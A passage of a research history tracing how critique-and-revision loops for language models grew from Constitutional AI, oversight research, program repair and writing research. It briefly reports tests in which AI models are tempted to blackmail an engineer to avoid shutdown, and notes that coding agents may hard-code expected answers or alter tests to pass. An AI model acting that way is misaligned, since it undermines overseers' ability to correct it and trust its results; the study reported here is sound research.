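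Crowdworkers also talked to the model fine-tuned on the revisions. They found it less harmful than the assistant trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than the one trained on human labels for harm, and less helpful than either. Constitutional revision alone did not match human feedback, but the full method, which adds reinforcement learning, did.

### Were the critiques needed?

Bai and colleagues compared their loop with direct revision, which skips the critique. With small models, revisions made after a critique scored better for harmlessness. With large models the two methods scored about the same, though revisions made after a critique were still slightly higher. In their list of contributions, they say that critiques improve harmlessness compared with direct revision, without mentioning model size.

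In samples from a 52-billion-parameter model, the team found some reasonable critiques, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. When an answer improves after a mistaken critique, the improvement probably comes less from the critique than from the revision request, which already lists the kinds of content to remove.

Saunders and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. Critiques helped only their larger models, and only when the model chose among several. The tasks probably explain the difference. To criticise a summary, a model has to compare it with a passage and notice what is missing. When a reply explains how to rob a shop, the fault is plain from the request, and a large model told to remove anything illegal needs no further hint. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway because they might make the model's reasoning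 more transparent and help it uncover subtler harms. Neither company's experiment gave strong evidence that a single self-written critique improves a large model's revision.

### Between oversight research and prompting

Constitutional AI belongs to both lines of research. Its loop of critique and revision uses only prompting until the fine-tuning at the end. The model was not trained to criticise or revise, whereas Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on tens of thousands of human examples. Earlier in 2022, the New York group had prompted a model to revise its answers using critiques written by people, but in Constitutional AI the model writes the critiques too. Anthropic released the prompts and worked examples in a public repository, so anyone with access to a capable model could have copied the loop that December.

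Constitutional AI took its stated purpose from research on AI oversight. The first motivation Bai and colleagues give is "scaling supervision", by which they mean using AI to help people supervise AI more efficiently. They argue that AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback, and that people will need such help once AI systems outperform them. They cite the debate and amplification proposals of 2018, and they thank Paul Christiano, who worked on both, for discussions. The OpenAI critics helped a person judge each answer, whereas in Constitutional AI people write the principles and a few examples and leave the judging to the model. Bai and colleagues acknowledge a danger in this, since it automates decisions further and may obscure how they are made.

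"Constitutional AI" calls the methods of Saunders and colleagues, Scheurer and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues "very similar" to its supervised stage. That is a fair description of the first two. Scheurer's group had a model revise its answers in light of written feedback and then fine-tuned on the revisions, which is the same sequence with a person as the critic.

It is a stretch for the third paper, *Ethical-Advice Taker* (Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), which took up an old idea of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, a machine that accepts advice as plain statements and acts on it. The researchers gave a question-answering model short stories that leave a question open. In one, an atheist gets off a flight to visit a Buddhist, and the question is which of them sneaked across the border illegally. Nothing in the story favours either man, so the model should score them equally. The researchers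 added a sentence of ethical advice to the story and checked whether the model's preference disappeared. As controls, they tried advice that encouraged the prejudice and advice on an unrelated subject.

The advice had little effect on the model, RoBERTa-large, or on the largest version of a bigger model, T5. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on a few thousand examples about religion made it follow advice about religion. Some of that effect carried over to ethnicity and almost none to gender. Like Constitutional AI, the experiment was an attempt to steer a model with principles written in ordinary language, but it involved no drafting, critique or revision.

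Two months after Constitutional AI, an overlapping team at Anthropic reported in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) that large models could now give less biased answers when asked to. The team tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion weights on ambiguous questions. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Without further instruction, models above 22 billion weights relied more on stereotypes as they got larger. Adding one sentence that asked for an unbiased answer cut the largest model's bias score by about 43 per cent. The reduction was about 84 per cent when the model was also asked to reason first about how to avoid bias.

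Ganguli and colleagues contrast this with Zhao and colleagues' result and attribute the difference mainly to model size and training with human feedback. RoBERTa-large, the model Zhao and colleagues used, has 345 million weights. The instructions could also overcorrect. In a test on admitting students to a law school class, the largest model went from favouring white applicants by 3 per cent to favouring Black applicants by 7 per cent.

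In this paper, "self-correction" means following an instruction given before the model answers, with no draft to critique or revise. The result still helps explain why critiques added little in Constitutional AI. If a large model can apply a moral principle as soon as somebody states it, having it describe the violation first adds little. Models that could act on written advice were also new in 2022, so several groups could have independently found uses for them at the same time.

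Later work disputes the extent of this ability. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenges the threshold of 22 billion parameters, and *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) finds that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback when correcting themselves.

Constitutional AI also draws on chain-of-thought prompting. Bai and colleagues use it in the reinforcement learning stage, where the model reasons step by step before choosing between two answers, and they describe the critiques as the same type of reasoning. Their critique and revision loop therefore comes partly from oversight research and partly from a technique for getting better answers to maths problems.

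### Whose idea it was, and what it was for

The paper gives an unusually specific account of its origins. Jared Kaplan came up with the main ideas, discussed them with Saurav Kadavath, Amanda Askell and Yuntao Bai, and ran some of the first experiments. Bai then developed the method further and ran most of the experiments. According to the paper, the ideas also took shape in conversations with many colleagues, including Ethan Perez of the New York group.

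Bai and colleagues therefore certainly knew of the earlier papers, which came first, and Perez gives a plausible route by which they could have adopted the loop. But they do not say that they took it from anyone. They call the earlier work "very similar" and describe their own as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They mention the OpenAI and New York papers twice more, both times as models for future work in which people would demonstrate good critiques for the AI to imitate. On this evidence, Constitutional AI is part of the same discussion as the earlier papers, but Kaplan and Bai could have reached the loop without them.

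The loop's purpose also limits how much the prompted methods can owe to it. It produced data to train a better assistant that wouldn't need to criticise itself before replying, and users never saw the revised answers. Apart from the example about Mercury, the loop dealt only with harm, so a researcher who wanted better code or arithmetic would have found a ready-made procedure in the paper but no evidence that it worked for those tasks.

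### What became of the critique step

In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that the preference judgements used in Constitutional AI's reinforcement learning stage are better known and more influential than its critique and revision stage. He says that Anthropic's own method has since "shifted substantially", but that critique methods are still used more widely to filter and generate training data. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the whole method on a small model, Llama 3-8B. Harmlessness improved by 40 per cent and helpfulness fell by 9 per cent, but the model's output also degenerated. The paper attributes this to revisions that were too poor to train on, and recommends having a stronger model check them.

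Newer pipelines often use a constitution without a critique step. *Open Character Training* (2025), which gives models 11 personas, uses hand-written constitutions to generate preference pairs and then has the models write introspective texts to train on. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) has a model answer questions with the constitution in its prompt, filters the answers, and trains on them with the constitution removed. Ganguli and colleagues suggested something similar in 2023. If a model answers well when told the principle, its answers can serve as training data without revision.

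Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a new constitution in January 2026. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company explains that its Claude models need to understand the reasons for behaving in certain ways, which a list of standalone rules doesn't supply. It traces its current practice back to Constitutional AI. Claude now uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data, including conversations, answers that fit its values and rankings of possible answers, but the post does not mention critiques.

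Rewriting is still part of the process, however. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of conversations Anthropic built in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts an answer, reviews the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the answer to fit that section better. The team tested models trained on these conversations in fictional scenarios that tempt an AI to do harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models acted harmfully about 1 per cent of the time. When the team left out the final rewrite, the figure was 19 per cent, slightly below the 22 per cent measured before this training.

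That is much stronger evidence for revision than anything in the 2022 paper, since it measures how the trained model behaves in situations unlike its training data. The comparison doesn't show whether the critique matters, because it removed the review and the rewrite together. Kutasov and colleagues also expect that newer models could merge the draft and the rewrite into one step. In a separate pipeline for documents about the constitution, a fresh copy of Claude lists a draft's problems and then writes an improved version, or copies the draft if it finds none. This is almost the same sequence as in 2022, but with a single round and a full document in place of a one-line principle. The team includes Askell, who helped develop the first experiments in 2022, and Jan Leike, the senior author of the OpenAI critique paper.

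Other researchers have used the loop without any training. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) prompts four models with seven to nine billion parameters to draft, criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests. *Statutory AI* (2026) runs four rounds of constitutional revision, without examples or fine-tuning, as a baseline for its own method, which uses legal norms. Two AI judges each found that the constitutional rounds cut the models' vulnerability by at least 42 percentage points and that the legal version cut it by at least 52.

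## Program repair and Self-Debugging

In software, a computer can supply much of the criticism by running a draft and reporting how it failed. Researchers in automated program repair were using this kind of criticism well before language models could write code. A repair tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It proposes changes to the code, known as patches, and tests them until one passes every test. This cycle resembles the critique-and-revise loop, so program repair is the obvious alternative source for the 2023 loops that worked on code. Over time, repair tools changed in how much information a failed attempt passed on and in what kind of system made the revisions.

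### From blind search to compiler messages

Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, described a repair method modelled on biological evolution. An overlapping team developed it into a tool that Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) present in *GenProg*. One of the 2009 examples is a short function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it prints the right answer, 55, and then runs forever. The method repairs such a program as follows:

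1. The tool records which lines the program visits in the failing test and in the passing ones. It concentrates on lines that only the failing test reaches.
2. It makes many variants by deleting statements, swapping them, or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the program. It never invents a statement, on the theory that a program missing a check in one place probably has a similar check in another.
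3. It runs the tests on every variant and scores each by the tests it passes. Higher-scoring variants are more likely to supply material for the next generation.
4. When a variant passes everything, the tool strips out any changes that turn out to be unnecessary.

For the divisor function, the repair is one inserted line that ends the program after it prints the answer. The method repaired ten C programs totalling 63,000 lines in under 200 seconds on average. GenProg later repaired 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source programs, at an average computing cost of $7.32 per repair.

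A failed attempt produced only a score, which showed that one variant was better than another but not why, and the revisions were random. The tests also had to cover what the program already did correctly. For example, Weimer and colleagues show a variant that prints the second number and stops. It passes the test with 0 and 55, but for 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21.

Neural networks made it possible to learn program repair from examples and to use more of what the computer reported. *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2020) introduced DrRepair, a system that reads compiler messages. A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run, and when it can't, it reports a line number and a reason. The reported line is often not the one that needs fixing. In one of the paper's examples, the compiler reports an error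 on line 9, where the program treats the variable `a` as a piece of text, but the mistake is on line 5, which declares `a` as a single character. DrRepair links each symbol in the message to every place it appears in the code, predicts which line is at fault and rewrites it. It then repeats the process on the new program, for up to five attempts.

To get enough training examples, Yasunaga and Liang took about 310,000 working C++ programs and damaged them automatically, for instance by deleting a bracket or changing a type. This produced about 1.5 million broken programs with known repairs. They tested the system on beginners' C programs that did not compile, and it made 68.2 per cent of them compile.

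In the same paper, a simpler version of the network repaired 62.5 per cent of the students' programs when it could read compiler messages and 34.0 per cent when it could not. On artificially damaged programs, it repaired a line almost equally well with or without the messages. Without them, it had apparently learned patterns in the artificial damage that did not help much with real mistakes.

The system could also correct code written by another model. On a task of translating informal line-by-line descriptions into C++, adding repair to a search raised the success rate from 32.5 to 38.5 per cent on one test set and from 51.0 to 57.0 per cent on another, with up to 100 attempts per program. So by 2020 there was a working loop in which one model wrote a draft, a compiler reported its errors and a second model revised it.

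In their conclusion, Yasunaga and Liang also propose applying the idea beyond code, to "learning to edit essays based on written feedback" and to learning from users in dialogue. They argue that a message can be much more informative than the single number that reinforcement learning uses as a reward. Scheurer's group in New York made a similar argument in 2022 for using written comments instead of choices between two answers. The repair literature thus contained the general case for revising from feedback in words two years before the OpenAI critique paper.

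A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so compiling is a weak check. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used test results instead, in two ways. During training, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all its tests, −0.3 if it failed a test, −0.6 if it crashed and −1 if it did not compile. A second network, called a critic, learned to predict these outcomes, and *CodeRL* used its predictions to assign credit to individual parts of a program. The critic produces probabilities and does not describe what is wrong.

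To answer a question, the finished system writes a batch of programs and runs them on the example tests that come with the problem. If some programs pass, the system keeps their most promising opening sections and writes new endings. If all of them fail, it passes the best ones to a separate repair model, along with the kind of failure and a more specific label such as "syntax error". The researchers allowed only one round of this. With one attempt at each problem, their model solved 2.7 per cent of APPS, a collection of programming exercises and competition questions, which was the best result on the benchmark at the time. Models whose first drafts failed so often were unlikely to repair their own work from a prompt.

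### Repair as a conversation

By January 2023, general language models were good enough at code for researchers to drop the separate repair model. *Conversational Automated Program Repair* (Xia and Zhang, 2023) kept failed patches and their test results in the prompt. The usual practice was to give a model the same prompt repeatedly and test each patch it produced. Xia and Zhang objected that the model often repeated patches that had already failed and never saw the tests.

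They illustrate this with a function that should list the prime numbers up to a given limit but returns an empty list for 2. The model's first patch fixes that case, but for 4 it returns 2 and 4 instead of 2 and 3. A script adds the patch and this result to the prompt, with a note that the patched function is still incorrect and a request for another patch. The second patch corrects the original mistake, a single wrong word, but stops counting one number too soon. The script adds the new failure to the prompt, and the third patch passes every test. If three turns do not produce a working patch, the conversation starts over.

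Xia and Zhang tested the method on 30 small bugs in Python and 30 in Java. It did better than repeated prompting for every model on which they compared the two. A model with six billion weights went from 22 to 27 correct repairs in Python and from 18 to 22 in Java, and it needed fewer attempts per bug. OpenAI's Codex, which specialises in code, had almost no room to improve, going from 29 to 30 in Python and from 28 to 29 in Java.

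More detailed feedback also helped. A two-billion-parameter model found 20 Python patches that passed the tests when the script reported only that the patch was wrong, and 26 when it also reported the failing test. Longer conversations helped up to three or four turns, after which successes fell, perhaps because the smaller models could not handle so many failed patches at once.

This is a prompted critique-and-revise loop with external feedback that came out about two months before Self-Refine and Reflexion. Xia and Zhang cite neither *Constitutional AI* nor the OpenAI critique paper. They cite the chain-of-thought paper for multi-step prompting, and the closest predecessor they acknowledge is the 2021 study of code generation by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google, in which people corrected a model's programs by telling it what was wrong. They present their contribution as replacing the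 person with automatic tests. Saunders and colleagues had cited the same 2021 study among their sources on revision, so research on program repair and research on oversight share at least this source.

Alignment research may have contributed indirectly to program repair through the model itself. Xia and Zhang also tried ChatGPT, typing in the prompts by hand because OpenAI did not yet offer programmatic access. Within three attempts, ChatGPT repaired 28 of the Python bugs and 26 of the Java bugs, compared with 24 and 21 for Codex. They attribute this partly to ChatGPT's size and partly to its training for dialogue with human feedback. Researchers including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the oversight proposals of 2018, had developed that kind of training for language models. However, ChatGPT was probably more than ten times larger than Codex, and the experiment cannot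 separate the effect of size from that of training.

Xia and Zhang's follow-up, *Keep the Conversation Going* (2023), applied the method to a collection of 337 real bugs from open-source Java projects. It fixed 162 of them at an average cost of 42 cents each. It fixed 15 more bugs than the best earlier tool on one part of the collection and 17 more on the other.

### How Self-Debugging works

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google, released Self-Debugging the same month as that follow-up. The experiments mainly used the version of Codex called code-davinci-002. A few worked examples in the prompt show the model how to go through the steps:

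1. The model writes a program. If it writes several, the procedure takes the one whose output is most common among those that run without error, after discarding any that fail the available tests.
2. The computer runs the program.
3. The model explains the program in ordinary language, if the variant calls for this.
4. A feedback message goes into the prompt, and the model writes a new version. The steps from running the program onward repeat until the feedback is that the program is correct, or until ten turns have passed. Most successful runs end within three.

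The feedback varies in detail. Simple feedback is one sentence stating whether the program is right or wrong. Unit-test feedback adds the test results, such as an error message or a wrong output. Code explanation adds the model's line-by-line account of what its program does, as in rubber duck debugging.

The clearest case for explanation is a task without tests, in which the model translates a question about a database into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One question in the Spider benchmark asks for the countries where English and French are official languages. The model's query found all countries where people speak both. The query ran and returned a list, so the output didn't reveal the mistake. The model then explained the query clause by clause and summed up that it returned countries with both English and French "as languages". When it compared this summary with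 the question, it found that the query didn't require the languages to be official, and it added the missing condition.

No one had told the model that the query was wrong, so this is close to intrinsic self-correction. It is not a pure case, because the prompt also included the first rows of the query's result.

### What each kind of feedback added

Chen and colleagues ran the method on three tasks. The SQL task had no tests. The second was translating 560 C++ functions into Python, with all ten tests for each function available to the model. The third was writing short Python programs from descriptions in a benchmark called MBPP, with one test visible and two hidden. The table gives the percentages of correct programs. The two Python tasks started from a single draft, and the SQL task from the query that won a majority vote among several drafts:

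| Task | Before debugging | Simple feedback | With test results | With explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question to SQL | 81.3 | 81.3 | no tests | 84.1 |
| C++ to Python | 80.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| Description to Python | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 |

On SQL, explanation improved results by 2 to 3 points regardless of the number of initial drafts, and by 9 points on the hardest questions. Simple feedback did not help, because with only a few examples the model could not distinguish correct queries from wrong ones and made no meaningful changes.

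On the translation task, the full method gained 12 points, but simple feedback alone produced about three quarters of that gain. Telling the model "this is wrong" was useful because the judgment came from running the tests. The loop revised only programs that failed, and the same tests decided the final score, which resembles an oracle setting. This is fairly realistic for translation, since a programmer can run the old program to find out what the new one should return. The MBPP task was stricter because a draft could pass the visible test and still be wrong, and the model had to judge for itself whether to continue.

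When tests were available, adding explanations raised accuracy by less than a point. Chen and colleagues give several reasons. A failed test already makes the error easy to recognise, and explanations take up room in the prompt, so on MBPP only three worked examples fit instead of six. When a draft was far from correct, the model tended to write a new program from scratch. Even without any debugging, asking the model to explain the C++ code before translating it raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, so part of the benefit may come from working through the problem in words rather than from finding mistakes.

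An appendix added in a later version shows that the gains depend on the quality of the first draft. GPT-3.5, a successor to Codex, translated 89.1 per cent of the functions correctly without any debugging, and the best debugging loop raised this to 92.7. The gain was less than 4 points, compared with 12 for Codex, mainly because GPT-3.5's first drafts were better.

Chen and colleagues mention the most telling result on the question of descent only in their conclusion. In preliminary tests, they had the model write messages about semantic errors in its code, the part of Self-Debugging that most resembled the oversight researchers' critiques. These messages brought no further benefit beyond the line-by-line explanation.

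### What Chen and colleagues credit

The introduction to the Self-Debugging paper starts from program repair methods that train a separate model to fix predicted code, and presents Self-Debugging as a way to get the same benefit without the extra training. The related-work section cites DrRepair for its use of compiler errors and other papers for their use of execution traces, which record what a program does as it runs. The reference list of the October 2023 version also includes CodeRL, but not GenProg or either paper by Xia and Zhang, whose January method is very close to Self-Debugging with unit-test feedback. As far as the citations show, the two teams developed that part of the method separately.

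Self-Debugging's first author, Xinyun Chen, links it directly to the repair literature. Chen had co-written a 2019 paper on running programs to guide how they are written, and a 2020 paper, with Kavi Gupta and others, on training a model to repair machine-written programs after executing them. Chen was working on the cycle of drafting, running and repairing programs before either company published on critiques. The Self-Debugging paper's acknowledgements also include Jacob Austin and Charles Sutton, who had worked on the 2021 Google study.

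One of the two observations that inspired Self-Debugging is that models can describe their own solutions. Chen and colleagues support it by citing chain-of-thought prompting and its successors, including methods that have a model reason by writing code. They also call their explanation format "relevant in spirit to chain-of-thought prompting". Explanation is the most distinctive part of Self-Debugging, so the method owes a more specific debt to chain-of-thought prompting than to critique research.

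The Self-Debugging paper describes *Constitutional AI* at some length, covering both its revisions and its AI-generated preference judgements, and cites it alongside Anthropic's work on moral self-correction as evidence that model-written critiques can reduce harm. It cites the OpenAI critique paper once, in a group with Reflexion and RCI, for improving performance on language and reasoning tasks. The citation doesn't mention the OpenAI paper's main finding, that critiques help human evaluators.

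Angelica Chen, Ethan Perez and others in the New York group published a paper on code in March 2023. The Self-Debugging paper cites it for the claim that large models could not yet correct code without outside help such as tests or human instructions. Self-Debugging's SQL experiments respond to that claim.

These credits show that Chen and colleagues knew of the critique research and may have been encouraged by it. Self-Debugging seems unlikely to have depended on that research, though, because the lead author's earlier work already supplied the cycle, the explanation step came from prompting research and programmers' habits, and strong code models had just become available to everyone.

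### Repairing a draft or writing another

Repairing a program uses computation that could go toward a fresh attempt, and where tests are available, a programmer can instead generate many programs and keep one that passes. In *Demystifying GPT Self-Repair for Code Generation*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) asked whether repair still solves more problems when both methods have the same budget. They counted every token (word fragment) the model wrote, including its explanations of what had gone wrong, and compared the share of problems solved at each budget with the share solved by independent drafts alone.

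On 300 problems from APPS, GPT-3.5's success rate when it repaired its own code was equal to or lower than its rate without repair at every token budget. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, benefited modestly. With 7,000 tokens per problem, enough for about 45 independent drafts, repair raised its success rate from 66 to 71 per cent.

For the same budget, repairing many drafts once each worked better than repairing a few drafts several times, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a program that is nearly right. The final version of the paper, retitled *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, adds an open model, Code Llama, and an easier benchmark, HumanEval. Code Llama and GPT-3.5 both gained on HumanEval, but on APPS only GPT-4 benefited significantly. In 2022, the OpenAI critique team's comparison at equal compute had suggested the same for summaries.

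Self-Debugging's results partly answer the objection. On SQL, one draft with debugging matched the accuracy of 16 drafts without it, and 8 drafts with debugging beat 32. These comparisons count programs rather than tokens, so they leave out the explanations, which can be longer than the query. The SQL task also differs from APPS in a way that favours repair. On APPS, Olausson and colleagues gave the procedure every test, so one correct program among 45 was enough to solve the problem. Without tests, the SQL baseline had no sure way to recognise the correct program and had to choose by majority vote. Repair by explanation therefore has a greater advantage over repeated sampling when answers are hard to check.

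Olausson and colleagues also changed the source of the criticism to find which step limited self-repair. When GPT-4 explained the errors in GPT-3.5's programs, the success rate at 7,000 tokens was 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for plain sampling. They then had 16 experienced programmers write comments on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6 per cent of the time with the human comments and 33.3 per cent with its own. On competition-level problems the gap was proportionally wider, at 14.7 against 3.7 per cent.

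When the team read the comments, they judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 to be obviously inaccurate, against 7 of the 80 written by people. The programmers sometimes said they were unsure, and GPT-4 never did. So in 2023 GPT-4 was better at revising code than at criticising it, and it revised more successfully when given better criticism. This supports the oversight researchers' interest in training critics, though Olausson and colleagues do not cite their work and discuss self-repair as a branch of code repair. The figures come from models now several generations old, and a stronger model may be much better at criticising its own code.

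### Tests in today's coding agents

Research on repair loops with language models has continued. *ContrastRepair* (2024) gives ChatGPT pairs of tests whose differences help locate the cause of a bug, and reports better results than earlier tools on three benchmarks. By 2025 the approach was established enough for a separate paper on where it fails, *Studying and Understanding the Effectiveness and Failures of Conversational LLM-Based Repair* (2025). *CausalRepair* (2026) uses slicing, which reduces a program to the statements that affect a particular result, and still cites Xia and Zhang's 2023 follow-up.

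Coding agents have made the loop an ordinary part of programming. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code edit files, run the project's tests, read the output and edit again, often many times before a person looks at the result. Researchers fixed the order of the steps and wrote the examples in Self-Debugging, whereas the model in an agent largely decides when to run a test, what to inspect and whether to start afresh. Agents can also write tests, which helps with the limitation Olausson and colleagues pointed out in 2023, that real software rarely has a test for every piece of code.

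A loop that stops when the tests pass can still accept an incorrect program, the same weakness as in the divisor example from 2009. Le and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model shown the tests might occasionally write the expected answers into the program. More capable agents have more ways to pass without solving the problem, including changing the tests. A reviewer that reads the code can catch some of what a test run misses, and the automated reviewer that OpenAI was using in 2025 grew out of its research on critics. In present-day software work, the cycle of testing and repairing comes mostly from program repair, while at least one of the critics checking the outcome comes from oversight research.

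## Post-editing, models of writing and Self-Refine

Researchers who wanted computers to improve prose could not rely on tests, as program repair did, because a translation or a short story can be poor in many ways without causing a crash. They learned from human corrections instead, first of machine translations and later of many kinds of text. This research is older than the work on AI oversight, and several of the people behind Self-Refine came from it. For most of the field's history, its systems revised text without stating what was wrong with it.

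### Learning from corrected translations

Translation companies often pay people to correct a machine's rough translation, which is called post-editing. Automatic post-editing trains a second system to make these corrections, using triples of the original sentence, the machine's translation and the corrected version. This is useful when a translation system keeps making the same mistakes and nobody can change it, for instance because another company owns it. In 1994, Kevin Knight and Ishwar Chander described an early example, a program that chose the articles in English text after it had been machine-translated from Japanese. Japanese has no words for "a" and "the", so the translations often got them wrong.

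From 2015 the annual WMT meetings on machine translation ran a shared task in post-editing, in which every team trained on the same triples and corrected the same unseen translations. The organisers measured how many edits each output still needed to match the human correction. In the first year, no team beat the baseline of leaving the translations unchanged. In 2016 the best team, Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt and Roman Grundkiewicz, beat it by about 3 points. Real triples were scarce, so they made millions of artificial ones by translating German sentences into English and back, and treating the result as a faulty draft of the original. DrRepair's training data, with its deliberately damaged programs, followed the same principle. As translation systems improved, fewer sentences needed correction, and the baseline became harder to beat.

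A post-editing system performs direct revision, working only from the source and the draft. So do deliberation networks, which Yingce Xia and colleagues introduced in 2017. An ordinary translation network writes from left to right and can't take account of words it has not yet written. A deliberation network has a second stage that rewrites the translation using the whole first draft. Xia and colleagues justified the design by pointing out that people polish what they write, and Madaan and colleagues made the same comparison six years later.

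### Models of the writing process

For that comparison, Madaan and colleagues cite a theory of writing that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. Flower and Hayes recorded people thinking aloud as they wrote, and divided the work into planning, turning ideas into sentences, and reviewing, which included evaluating the text and revising it. Evaluating and revising correspond closely to critique and revision. But Flower and Hayes rejected the textbook picture of writing as a series of stages. Their writers judged half-finished sentences, changed the plan in the middle of a paragraph and constantly moved back and forth between the processes. A loop that finishes a draft, criticises all of it and then rewrites it is closer to the textbook picture.

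By 2022 several systems imitated the way people write. The model in *PEER* (2022), short for "plan, edit, explain, repeat", learned mainly from the edit histories of Wikipedia articles. A user or the model writes a plan, which is an instruction for the next change. The model then makes the change, explains it in a comment or by pointing to a reference, and starts again until the text needs no more work. The plan serves as a critique, although it describes the next change rather than the problem with the text.

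Fine-tuning on edits was not the only option. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, used GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words, far longer than earlier systems could keep coherent. They observed that a human writer doesn't produce a long document in one go, and they built a procedure with four steps:

1. Plan: from a short premise, GPT-3 writes a setting, up to three characters and an outline.
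2. Draft: GPT-3 writes the next passage from a prompt that a program rebuilds each time. The prompt contains the relevant characters, a summary of recent events and the last passage in full.
3. Rewrite: GPT-3 produces several versions of the passage, and two small trained models choose the one that best fits the preceding text and the outline.
4. Edit: GPT-3 lists facts about each character, such as age or occupation, and a program stores them. If a new passage contradicts a stored fact, the program turns the original fact into an instruction, and GPT-3 corrects the passage.

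The fourth step is a critique-and-revise loop with a very narrow critic. The system finds a fault in its own draft, describes it in words and rewrites the passage, with no person involved. Yang's team published the method in October 2022, two months before *Constitutional AI*. They did not try a general critic, because comparing every statement in a story with every other produced many false contradictions.

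Human readers judged 60 per cent of the Re3 stories to have a coherent plot, compared with 45.7 per cent of stories that GPT-3 wrote by continuing its own text. They judged 64 per cent of the Re3 stories and 44 per cent of the GPT-3 stories to be relevant to the premise. These numbers measure all four steps together, so they don't show how much the editing contributed.

### Feedback from users

Aman Madaan and Niket Tandon, the first two names on the Self-Refine paper, had been working on feedback in ordinary language since 2021. In December of that year they published *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) with Peter Clark and Yiming Yang, who also became co-authors of Self-Refine. They wanted a trained model to keep improving without retraining, and they tested this on a model that writes the steps for reaching a goal. Asked how to see an alligator, it produced a plan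 in which driving to the zoo and getting in the car could happen in either order. A user wrote "Get in a car before driving", and a second model, the corrector, turned this general remark into a specific change to the plan.

The system then stored the remark in a memory and reused it on similar plans without the user's help. To train the corrector, the researchers collected 1,542 examples of plans, feedback and corrections from crowdworkers. Given the right feedback, the corrector produced exactly the expected change in 38 per cent of test cases, compared with 3.5 per cent for a corrector that saw only the faulty plan. Remarks recalled from memory helped much less, improving results by up to 7 points in a controlled test.

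Tandon and colleagues trace the idea of remembering failures to AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s. They build on work by Ahmed Elgohary and colleagues on repairing database queries for their use of natural-language corrections. Saunders and colleagues cited the same work six months later for their revision experiment, so the two lines of work had a common source before either could have learned from the other.

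In 2022 the same four researchers published a version that needed no trained corrector. If GPT-3 answered the question "What word is similar to good?" with a word that sounds similar, a user could explain that the question meant a word with a similar meaning. The system stored the explanation and added it to the prompt for later similar questions. People still had to notice the mistakes and write the feedback.

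### A corrector trained on its own attempts

Madaan and colleagues name a different paper as possibly the closest to their own. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, started from the complaint that a language model which gets an answer nearly right has to begin again from nothing. They kept the model that writes the draft and trained a separate corrector to improve it. Unlike in post-editing, no person supplied any corrections. The training works as follows:

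1. The first model writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores each answer. In arithmetic the score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not.
2. The program pairs each answer with any better answer to the same problem.
3. It selects pairs for training, favouring those with a large improvement in score and a small change in wording.
4. The corrector learns to turn the worse answer of a pair into the better one.
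5. The corrector's own attempts go into the pool, and the process repeats.

For a worse answer *y* and a better one *y*′, with *v* for the score and *s* for the similarity of the two texts, the chance of selecting a pair is proportional to

exp(α·[*v*(*y*′) − *v*(*y*)] + β·*s*(*y*, *y*′))

where α and β set how much weight the improvement and the similarity get. The similarity term makes the corrector keep what is good in a draft. In one example a program works out how long Jennifer spends grooming two dogs at 20 minutes each for 30 days. The draft multiplies correctly but gives the answer in minutes when the question asks for hours, and the corrector adds a division by 60.

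On a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, a model with 1.3 billion weights solved 8.6 per cent alone and 21.3 per cent with a corrector of the same size. It solved 24.2 per cent in an oracle setting, where the corrector revised only wrong answers. In the same setting, the small corrector raised the score of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size from 36.8 to 45.9 per cent. On a test of offensive language, correction reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52 to 2.6 per cent.

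Two details of the paper anticipate Self-Refine. Welleck and colleagues remark in passing that one could prompt a single language model to fill both roles, although they train a separate one. They also tried adding written feedback. For arithmetic, they gave GPT-3 the problem, the attempted program and the correct solution, and asked for a hint, such as to subtract 3. The system solved 81.8 per cent of a mixed set of problems with the hints and 74.3 per cent without them. GPT-3 could see the answer, so its hints may have given it away, and the researchers treat the result only as a sign that feedback could work.

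### How Self-Refine works

Madaan and colleagues combined a prompted corrector with a prompted critic that cannot see the answer. Their loop uses three prompts, each with worked examples of its step. The drafting prompt contains inputs with outputs. The critique prompt adds feedback on each output, and the revision prompt adds an improved output that follows the feedback. The revision prompt also includes every earlier draft and critique so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes.

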